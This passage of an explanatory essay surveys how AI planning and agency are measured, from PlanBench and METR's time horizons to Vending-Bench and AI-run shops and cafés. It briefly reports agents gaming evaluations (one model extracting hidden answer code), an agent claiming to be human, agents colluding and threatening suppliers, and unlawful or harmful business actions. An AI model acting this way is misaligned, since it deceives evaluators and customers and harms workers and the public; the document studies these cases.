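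The researchers then looked for the longest list of words that each reasoning model could add up in one turn with at least 80% success. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If accuracy was the same at every step, GPT-5 got about 99.99% of the steps right and Claude 4 Sonnet about 99.95%. A test of single steps would barely have distinguished these two models, but GPT-5 could handle a task five times as long. Sinha and colleagues point out that real tasks, unlike this one, may have several good plans and allow for corrections. They also measure task length in steps, whereas the research group METR measures it by how long the task takes a skilled human.

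Software can compensate for unreliable execution. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without special training in reasoning. Their harness worked as follows:

1. It gave the model a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked only for the next move and the position that would result.
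2. It threw away answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more likely to be wrong.
3. It kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, and then used that answer to set up the next request.

If an answer is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right one wins such a vote with probability p^3 / (p^3 + (1 − p)^3). At 99.9% accuracy, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves. Without voting, the model would have almost no chance of completing a million moves without an error. Whether the same model succeeds at this task therefore depends on the harness. The model doesn't have to find a plan in either case, because the researchers supplied one.

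Voting works only if the model's mistakes are spread across moves rather than concentrated on a few. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) also gave models the strategy and asked for one move at a time. On the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini had a low error rate on every move. On large Checkers Jumping puzzles, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 made almost no errors on most moves but were wrong more than half the time on a few, where asking again produced more votes for the wrong answer.

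The p^n formula has a serious limitation because it applies a model's average accuracy per move, p, to all n moves. Suppose a model always gets 194 of a puzzle's 195 moves right and always gets the other one wrong. Its average accuracy is 99.5%, so the formula predicts that it will succeed about 37% of the time, but it will never solve the puzzle.

The difficult moves did not require deep planning either. The models mostly chose the right move but miscounted a long row of identical checkers when writing out the new position. To get around this, Pushkin and Abbé had the model predict eight moves ahead from several recent positions and combined the predictions. With 13 checkers of each colour, this raised o4-mini's success rate from 0% to 76%.

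### Planning with disguised blocks

The longer record of planning tests comes from *PlanBench* (2022), whose problems include Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle. According to *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), the player can hold only one block at a time and can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. Planning matters more in Blocksworld than in the Tower of Hanoi because every problem can have a different starting position and goal.

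Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules of Blocksworld but renames the objects and relations, so a model cannot rely on what it has read about blocks. GPT-4 solved only 26 of 600 problems with misleading names (4.3%) and 12 of 600 with random ones (2%). The PlanBench researchers concluded that GPT-4 had probably solved ordinary Blocksworld problems by pattern matching, not reasoning.

Newer models do far better. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% on four PlanBench sets, including Mystery Blocksworld, without outside help. GPT-5.4 did much worse by itself but solved every problem in three of the four sets when used within a system built around a formal planning language. Some models need long reasoning to solve the disguised problems. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the open model QwQ-32B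 typically wrote 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve one Mystery Blocksworld problem.

PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, so they are now too small to test the best models. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created 360 new problems of eight kinds, some with hundreds of blocks and solutions of more than 1,000 steps. The latest version of their study includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. For comparison, the researchers ran conventional planning programs with a limit of 30 minutes per problem.

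| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini's written reasoning showed that, despite the disguise, it often recognised four of the eight kinds of problem from their structure, for example identifying the box-pushing game Sokoban. It never recognised the other four, yet the disguise reduced its total on them by only seven, from 141 to 134. Its total on the four it could recognise also fell by seven. Recognition therefore seems to have helped little, and it is no longer plausible that the best models plan only by matching familiar words.

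Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and built the goal from there, which works but can waste moves. Finding the shortest plan is harder, and they write that conventional planners are still decisively better at it. The gap may be smaller on Blocksworld. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro consistently came close to the shortest plan there, even when the researchers disguised the problem as a graph.

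### Why puzzles do not test initiative

Solving hundreds of new problems without tools is strong evidence that a model can plan when it knows the goal, the permitted moves and the starting position. It is much weaker evidence of general intelligence, because Scorpion Maidu did nearly as well and can only solve planning problems. The puzzles also do not test whether a model can adjust its plan when something unexpected happens, such as a block falling or a printer missing a deadline, because every permitted move in them succeeds.

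These puzzles leave out initiative for the same reason as the two AGI test batteries: somebody else sets every task.

The impossible River Crossing puzzles came closest to testing something like initiative, though by accident. Lawsen wrote that models had scored zero for correctly recognising that there was no solution, although he gave no examples. A model that pointed this out and suggested a bigger boat would have found a problem that the researchers who set the puzzle had not mentioned, but Apple's scoring had no way to give it credit.

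## METR's measurement of how long a task an AI can finish

Counting moves works for comparing a puzzle with a larger version of itself, but not for comparing different kinds of task, such as solving the Tower of Hanoi and fixing a bug. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's graph of rising time horizons has strongly influenced forecasts of AI progress. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the team behind the *AI 2027* scenario called METR's benchmark the best one available "for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

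### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method:

1. Pay software engineers and other specialists to attempt each task, and record how long the successful attempts take. The task's length is the geometric mean of those times. If one engineer takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the length is √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes.
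2. Have each AI agent attempt each task several times (about eight in the original study, six now). A program marks every attempt. If it gives a graded score, the researchers turn that into success or failure with a pass mark based on human performance.
3. Fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.
4. Find the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

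The curve is

P(success) = σ(β × log2(h / t))

where t is the task's length, h is the agent's time horizon, β is the slope and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The researchers choose the h and β that best fit each agent's successes and failures. Because of the logarithm, going from one minute to two counts as much as going from four hours to eight. Psychologists use similar curves, but they usually work out how difficult a question is from how many test-takers get it right, whereas METR uses a clock.

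Suppose an agent has a time horizon of one hour and a slope of 1. It has even odds of completing a one-hour task. Each halving of the task's length multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and each doubling divides them by the same amount. A 15-minute task is two halvings away, so the odds of success are about 7.4 to 1, or an 88% chance. A four-hour task is two doublings away, so the chance is 12%.

An agent with a 50% time horizon of one hour would have an 80% horizon of 23 minutes if its logistic success curve had a slope of 1 per doubling of task length. Kwa and colleagues found a larger gap in practice, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies a slope of about 0.6. With that slope, the same agent would succeed at about 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

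A one-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Before the main test, METR tries out the model on a separate, smaller set of tasks, chooses a suitable harness and fixes spurious failures. METR is therefore trying to measure capability, and the result applies to the model in that harness.

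### From one hour to 27

The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out a particular type of file from four names. In a 56-minute task, the agent has to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. In an eight-hour task, it has to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

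Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and estimated the lengths of 21 tasks. They calculated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds, and the best models had reached about an hour by March 2025.

In January 2026 METR expanded the suite to 228 tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that METR added 73 tasks, and that it removed 15 and changed 53, generally because their instructions were confusing, their scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

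The revision changed the estimates for the same models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different range of difficulty.

The first four estimates below come from the revised suite. The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR.

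| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

By then the suite was becoming too easy. Of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. In April the journalist Timothy B. Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

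METR then tested models on harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months works out at one doubling every 4.2 months, but the one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks.

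### What a longer horizon says about planning

A model's time horizon can grow without any improvement in its planning. People spend part of their working time looking things up. METR notes that agents do less of this and can often write code in one go. A task might take an engineer two hours because she has to learn an unfamiliar programming library, but need only a few steps from a model that already knows it.

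A long task may also consist of many easy pieces. METR excludes obvious cases such as 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems, which it counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times because 1,000 people could share the work. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried.

Many tasks fall between these extremes. Translating a large program into another language could take an engineer weeks, and the parts have to fit together at the end, but much of the work may be translating one function, running its tests and going on to the next. Human working time does not distinguish this from an equally long project in which every decision depends on the previous one.

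Kwa and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, better logical reasoning and better use of tools. Planning is not on their list. They also read the records of failed attempts by an older model, GPT-4, and a newer one, o1, and classified the main reason for each failure:

| Reason for failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
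| Faulty reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating an action that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

The samples are small, and o1 failed on harder tasks than GPT-4 did, so the table does not show that planning had stopped improving. The clearest change is that o1 rarely repeated an action that had failed. Adjusting to what happens is part of agency, so this change is better evidence of improved agency than of planning further ahead.

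Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early. Some of these may reflect a tendency to quit more than a lack of ability, and a harness that prompted the model to keep going might have turned a few of them into successes.

### Ord's constant failure rate

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why agents fail more often at longer tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he applied the idea of compounding step errors to human working time. For every minute that a task would take a person, the agent has the same chance of failing. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, with the time horizon as its half-life:

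P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Ord suggested that longer tasks contain more subtasks that can go wrong. If so, an agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. To finish longer projects, it would need a lower failure rate rather than a special talent for them.

Ord found that his model fitted METR's early data fairly well, but he said it might not apply to other sets of tasks. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, its predictions are close to those of METR's curve on short tasks and very different on long ones:

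| Task length | Ord's constant failure rate | METR's curve with a slope of 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 77% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 23% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 14% |

If the risk of failure per minute were constant, the 80% horizon would be about three times shorter than the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter, which suggests that the risk per minute is lower on long tasks than on short ones.

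Results from repeated attempts at the same task fit Ord's model even less well. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every task of a given length carried the same risk of failure, six attempts would all end the same way on fewer than one task in ten.

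In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, found a similar pattern across 26 AI models. They calculated that if a model's chance of success depended only on a task's length, its attempts at a task would all have the same result about 60% of the time, but the actual figure was 83%.

Ord's model could still hold in a weaker form, in which the failure rate is constant within each task but differs between tasks. This would also explain why success falls more slowly than his formula predicts, since an agent would keep completing the long tasks that suit it. But GPT-5's horizon would then be a poor guide to whether it can finish any particular two-hour task, because it could do some of these tasks reliably and others not at all.

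### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained and precisely specified, and a program can usually check the answers. Most work is messier. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as novelty, limited resources and a changing environment. Among tasks of similar length, agents did worse on the messier ones. They seemed to struggle when feedback was unclear or when they had to "proactively seek out relevant information".

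METR replies that agents improved at similar rates on the messier and the cleaner tasks. This is a good defence of the trend, but it does not show that an agent with an eight-hour horizon can do an ordinary day's work. METR agrees that such an agent can't, and expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

Automatic scoring also misses faults that matter to people. In an August 2025 follow-up, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of the work that reviewers examined was usable without changes. Common problems included missing documentation and too few tests.

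The November 2026 report includes tasks that require more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, models are improving. Newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

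In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap between benchmarks and real work, using data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performed inside the companies. His figures imply that models had an 80% time horizon of about 12 minutes on real work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He compared these with a horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's tasks, which is 133 times the OpenAI figure.

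But Naam extrapolated those 26.7 hours from the models' scores on an index that combines many other benchmarks; METR did not measure them. METR's own figure in November was 27 hours at 50% success. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter, the best models' 80% horizon would be 4.5 to 7 hours, and the gap would be 20 to 35 times. Some of the tasks in the companies' data may also have been impossible, an objection that Naam discusses.

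Even the smaller gap is large, and other evidence supports this. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees on tasks from the group's own work.

### How much the exact figures mean

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite had few tasks hard enough to find the model's limit. Cotra does not take the central figure of 12 hours literally. She points out that the human times for long tasks are also more likely to be estimates. In the January suite, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

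The trend is more reliable than the individual estimates. If METR overestimated every human time by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, tested the effect of such errors and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

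Ignoring failed human attempts makes the horizons too short, because a task that many people fail is harder than the times from successful attempts suggest. Including those failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, the hardest tasks would look shorter than they are, which could also affect the doubling time.

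The choice of people matters even more. On a small set of METR's own software tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. If the same ratios held for the November tasks, a 27-hour horizon would correspond to 1.5 to 5.4 hours of work for someone who knew the project.

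METR advises readers to think of its two-hour tasks as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. An employer with an experienced maintainer might find this comparison too generous to the AI. For testing intelligence, though, it is arguably fairer than comparing the AI with the maintainer, whose advantage comes largely from knowing the code, which the agent hasn't had a chance to learn.

Nguyen and Fithian argue that a task's difficulty for an AI does not rise evenly with the time it takes people. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI models than tasks that take two minutes. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's graph shows both as the same tenfold step. The relationship could change again beyond 30 hours, roughly the length of the longest tasks they studied.

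Their results partly support METR, though. They also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, these estimates almost matched METR's graph. The graph may therefore track ability at software tasks quite accurately, even if the hours on its vertical axis mean less than they seem to.

### What the evaluator decides

METR's test leaves out several parts of agency, because the evaluator chooses the goal, decides what counts as success and tells the agent to begin. The agent still decides how to pursue the goal, and may take many steps, check its results and change its approach.

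Agents sometimes cheat on test tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating attempts. Counting them as successes would credit the model with work it had not done, but counting them as failures might underestimate its ability, since it could perhaps have solved some of those tasks without cheating.

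METR could not test initiative just by removing the instructions, because its method, like an IQ test, requires everyone to attempt the same task. Engineers given a codebase but no instructions would choose different tasks.

Human working time is also a poor measure of how hard it is to notice a problem. Someone who had both the printer's email and the exhibition schedule, and knew to compare them, would need less than a minute to see that the catalogue would be late. That is a very short task on METR's scale, even though nobody at the museum had noticed the problem.

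## Running a shop for months, in simulation and in an office

METR's tasks come with precise instructions, but the owner of a business has to work out what needs doing. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing whether an AI could do this by giving it $100,000 and the instruction "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months".

Suleyman (2023), in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, argued that language models had almost passed Turing's test of conversation, and that passing it showed little about what they could achieve. GPT-4 could already outline a business strategy and draft advertisements. To make $1 million, an AI would also have to design a product, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run a marketing campaign. He thought this might be possible within two years.

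Suleyman wanted to test whether an AI could have a large effect on the world, rather than intelligence "as such". He called a system that could do this "artificial capable intelligence", a stage before AGI. His argument therefore mostly supports the modest claim that a system needs agency to be useful. Fortune (2023) reported that the test would measure an AI's ability to set goals, plan and carry out complex tasks, though the AI would choose only the smaller goals that lead to the main one, which Suleyman sets.

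Hackaday (2023) objected that most people would fail the test, and that a spreadsheet script for picking mutual funds could pass it, given enough time. The time limit rules out the script, since $100,000 growing at 7% a year takes 34 years to reach $1 million. The objection about people is harder to answer, because if most intelligent people would fail, failure is very weak evidence that a machine lacks intelligence.

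A seller could succeed by luck. If 50 equally able sellers each launch a product with a one-in-50 chance of becoming a craze, on average one of them will pass. Starting capital also matters, because a seller with $1,000 might not be able to afford a factory's minimum order. Results depend on legal access too. Suleyman accepted that a human would have to open the bank account, approve some decisions and sign the contracts, and an AI whose human took a week to sign would do worse than an identical one whose human signed within the hour.

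### A simulated vending machine

A simulation can give every model the same money and permissions, and can repeat the test. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) describe a simulation they built at their company, Andon Labs, in which an AI agent runs a single vending machine.

The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It can search the web, send emails, check its stock and its balance, and save notes. It instructs a second AI agent, which stands in for a human worker, to do physical work such as filling the machine and collecting the cash. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time, and the agent can also skip to the next morning. To get stock, it has to find a wholesaler, email an order and wait a few days. The wholesalers are real companies, but GPT-4o writes their replies.

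A run lasts for up to 2,000 messages and ends early if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million tokens, but the harness showed the model only the latest 30,000 at any time. The score is the agent's net worth, meaning its cash plus its unsold stock at wholesale prices. Each model had five runs. These are some of the results:

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Average items sold |
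| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Human | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 |

The human result comes from one person with no prior knowledge of the task, who played for five hours through a similar text interface. That run covered 67 simulated days, while o3-mini's runs seem to have averaged about 107. The person therefore earned about $5 a day and o3-mini about $4, so o3-mini's total is higher mostly because it played for longer.

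Results also varied widely between runs. Sonnet increased its net worth in only three of its five runs. In its best run it tracked how fast each product sold and worked out that sales rose at weekends, while in its worst it sold nothing. It still finished that worst run with $476, more than GPT-4o's average, because it stopped operating after paying only $24 in fees. Backlund and Petersson expect people to be much more consistent, but their evidence is that their one participant thought bankruptcy very unlikely.

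### How the agents broke down

Most breakdowns began with a small misunderstanding. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and the agent tried to restock on the morning of that date, but the goods arrived later in the day. Several models treated the missing goods as a disaster, when a person would probably have checked again in the afternoon.

In its worst run, Sonnet announced that the business had closed. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it tried to report a cybercrime to the FBI. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier daily legal threats and eventually gave the supplier one second to pay. o3-mini began writing its tool requests as ordinary sentences, which the harness could not carry out, and kept doing so for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave up, but hundreds of messages later it recovered when it noticed the date on an email it had already seen.

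None of this required planning far ahead. The plan to order, wait and restock was sound, but the agents failed to adjust when one step went wrong. The simulator also contributed, since the agents might have avoided many of these breakdowns if deliveries had arrived before they started work.

Backlund and Petersson tested whether the models broke down because their context had filled up. For each model, they compared the average day on which it reached the 30,000-token limit with the average day on which it stopped selling. Sonnet reached the limit on day 51 but kept selling until day 102, while Haiku stopped selling on day 8 and reached the limit on day 32. Across nine models, the correlation between the two days was only 0.167, so they concluded that growing context could not be the whole explanation.

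That correlation depends heavily on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 but did not reach the limit until day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. Even this would not show that a full context causes breakdowns, because a model that does more each day reaches the limit sooner and also uses up its 2,000 messages in fewer days. Backlund and Petersson tested this more directly by varying the limit for GPT-4o mini between 10,000 and 60,000 tokens. The agent did worse with more context, although they ran each setting only five times.

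### Newer versions of the test

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, and even the best models earn only a small fraction of that. In another version, Arena, several agents run competing machines and can make deals with one another.

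In *Vending-Bench*, a conference talk about the benchmark, Petersson (2026) ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 second and GPT-5.5 third. In a later test with competing machines, Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 with an average balance of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Competition can lower prices, so this balance is not directly comparable with the $63,000 estimate.

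Newer models do not always score higher. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, paid honest ones about twice as much, and rewrote the same strategy document around 100 times per run. Petersson attributes this to Anthropic having dropped a part of the training that was meant to develop business skills.

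Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort from "max" to "high". At "max" it wrote about five times as much reasoning, so the harness condensed its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that this made the agent forget more. If so, memory limits do cause some failures on the newer test, and the score partly depends on how the harness handles a long history.

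### Project Vend's first month

Andon Labs also worked with Anthropic to try the idea on real customers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nicknamed Claudius, ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Under its instructions, Claudius had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and chat with customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without telling Claudius, also acted as its wholesaler.

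Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, and it launched a pre-order service when an employee suggested one. But the shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind, although the six cans cost $15 online. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that had the same drink for free, and kept the price after a customer pointed this out.

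Claudius also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic's employees, who made up 99% of its customers. When one of them questioned this, Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it resumed within days. At one point it claimed to be a person and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

Anthropic blamed many of the mistakes on the harness, especially a lack of business tools and careful prompts. It also suspected that training Claude to be helpful had made it too willing to give customers what they asked for, which would be a matter of propensity more than capability. The discount episode fits this explanation, since Claudius could follow the argument against discounts, but Claudius may also have forgotten its decision.

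### Separating the model from the changes around it

The second phase went better. According to the December update to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared, and the business had expanded to New York and London. But Anthropic had changed many things along the way:

| Change | What followed | What else may have contributed |
| --- | --- | --- |
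| Claude Sonnet 4, and later 4.5, replaced 3.7 | Better results overall | Every other change in this table |
| Claudius had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them | Higher prices and more realistic delivery times | Better search tools and newer models |
| A second agent, called Seymour Cash, became chief executive | About 80% fewer discounts and half as many giveaways | Better prompts, and customers who had tired of asking for deals |
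| A third agent, Clothius, took over custom merchandise | A decent profit on many of the products | A laser etching machine that Andon Labs bought |

The best evidence that the harness helped comes from the required research, which Anthropic ranks among the most effective changes. An agent that has looked up the cost of a tungsten cube is less likely to sell it below that cost. Claudius could also now see what it had paid for each item in stock.

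The evidence that the chief executive, Seymour Cash, helped is much weaker. It approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Discounts fell, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Some nights it and Claudius drifted into long exchanges about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite its chief executive, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

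Nobody can tell from this how much the newer models contributed. To find out, Anthropic would have needed to run the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old tools. Researchers have since made this kind of swap on another benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. Even with such a test, the separate effects of the model and the tools might not add up to the total improvement, since a better customer database is of little use to a model that never consults it. Vending-Bench provides some of the missing evidence, because its first version gave every model the same harness. Sonnet's average was six times Haiku's, so the model clearly matters when the rest of the setup is the same.

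People also had to correct the agents. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. Claudius tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, and staff had to stop that too. It also announced that an employee called Mihir had become the real chief executive, based on votes it had never been shown, and the organisers had to take the job back from him.

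Anthropic then lent the shop to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where reporters had not yet lost interest in manipulating it. Futurism reports that the agents there, including one acting as chief executive, started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. The second phase's improvements had therefore not made the system robust, and its profits at Anthropic depended partly on who the customers were.

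### Larger businesses

Andon Labs continued the experiment outside Anthropic. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), by that month it had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, and agents made all the business decisions. Petersson says that the machines eventually seemed too easy, so the company moved on to a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The agents hired human staff for both.

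Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reported that the café's manager, a Gemini agent called Mona, arranged electricity, an internet connection and permits for outdoor seating. But within about a month it had spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and taken $5,700 in sales. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suggested that Mona forgot old orders once they dropped out of its context window. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reported that Luna, the agent in charge of the San Francisco shop, had also forgotten the policy it had written when it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts.

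Andon Labs later replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.5 at the café, and the results seemed to improve. This comparison has the same weakness as Project Vend, because Gemini had run the café during the publicity around its launch and GPT-5.5 took over under different conditions. The café was still not profitable in November. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, found that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of them the cost of running the model equalled or exceeded the takings. The first Vending-Bench did not charge agents for running the model.

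To compare models more fairly, Andon Labs now copies a real business at a chosen moment, including the agent's whole history, and continues it as a simulation with different models in charge. It first did this with one of its AI-run radio stations, where Gemini had played a song associated with Nazi marches at a listener's request. In 25 runs per model, Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never. Because the history and the request were the same in every run, the difference is much easier to attribute to the model than any result in Project Vend.

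### Money as a measure of intelligence

Profit is a demanding measure because an agent cannot raise it by describing a good strategy, and one foolish order can leave the agent short of cash for weeks. To do well in run after run, an agent must be coherent enough to keep prices, stock and cash in balance for months. It also needs some foresight, which has been tested in real businesses too. Petersson reports that the radio stations usually spent their income as soon as it arrived, often on new songs, and showed little sign of long-term investment.

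But profit also depends on knowing the market. In the first Vending-Bench, GPT-4o mini sold more items than the human player but earned less because its prices were too low. The right price in that simulation depends on three numbers that GPT-4o generates for each product: its normal price, its normal sales, and how strongly sales respond to a change in price.

Suppose a drink costs $1 wholesale and ten people a day buy it at the normal price of $2, for a daily profit of $10. If the agent raises the price to $2.40 and sales fall by 30%, seven people buy the drink and the profit falls to $9.80. If sales fall by only 10%, nine people buy it and the profit rises to $12.60. An agent can find out which would happen by trying both prices, and such experiments are a good sign of agency. But an agent whose guesses about drinks happen to match GPT-4o's can set the right price without any experiment.

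The simulator's rules also affect how much of its ability an agent can show. GPT-4o mini sold far fewer items when it started with $100 instead of $500. When the daily fee rose from $2 to $5, every run ended within 100 simulated days. But removing the fee did not increase sales. The agent seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day, although nothing prevented it from ordering more stock.

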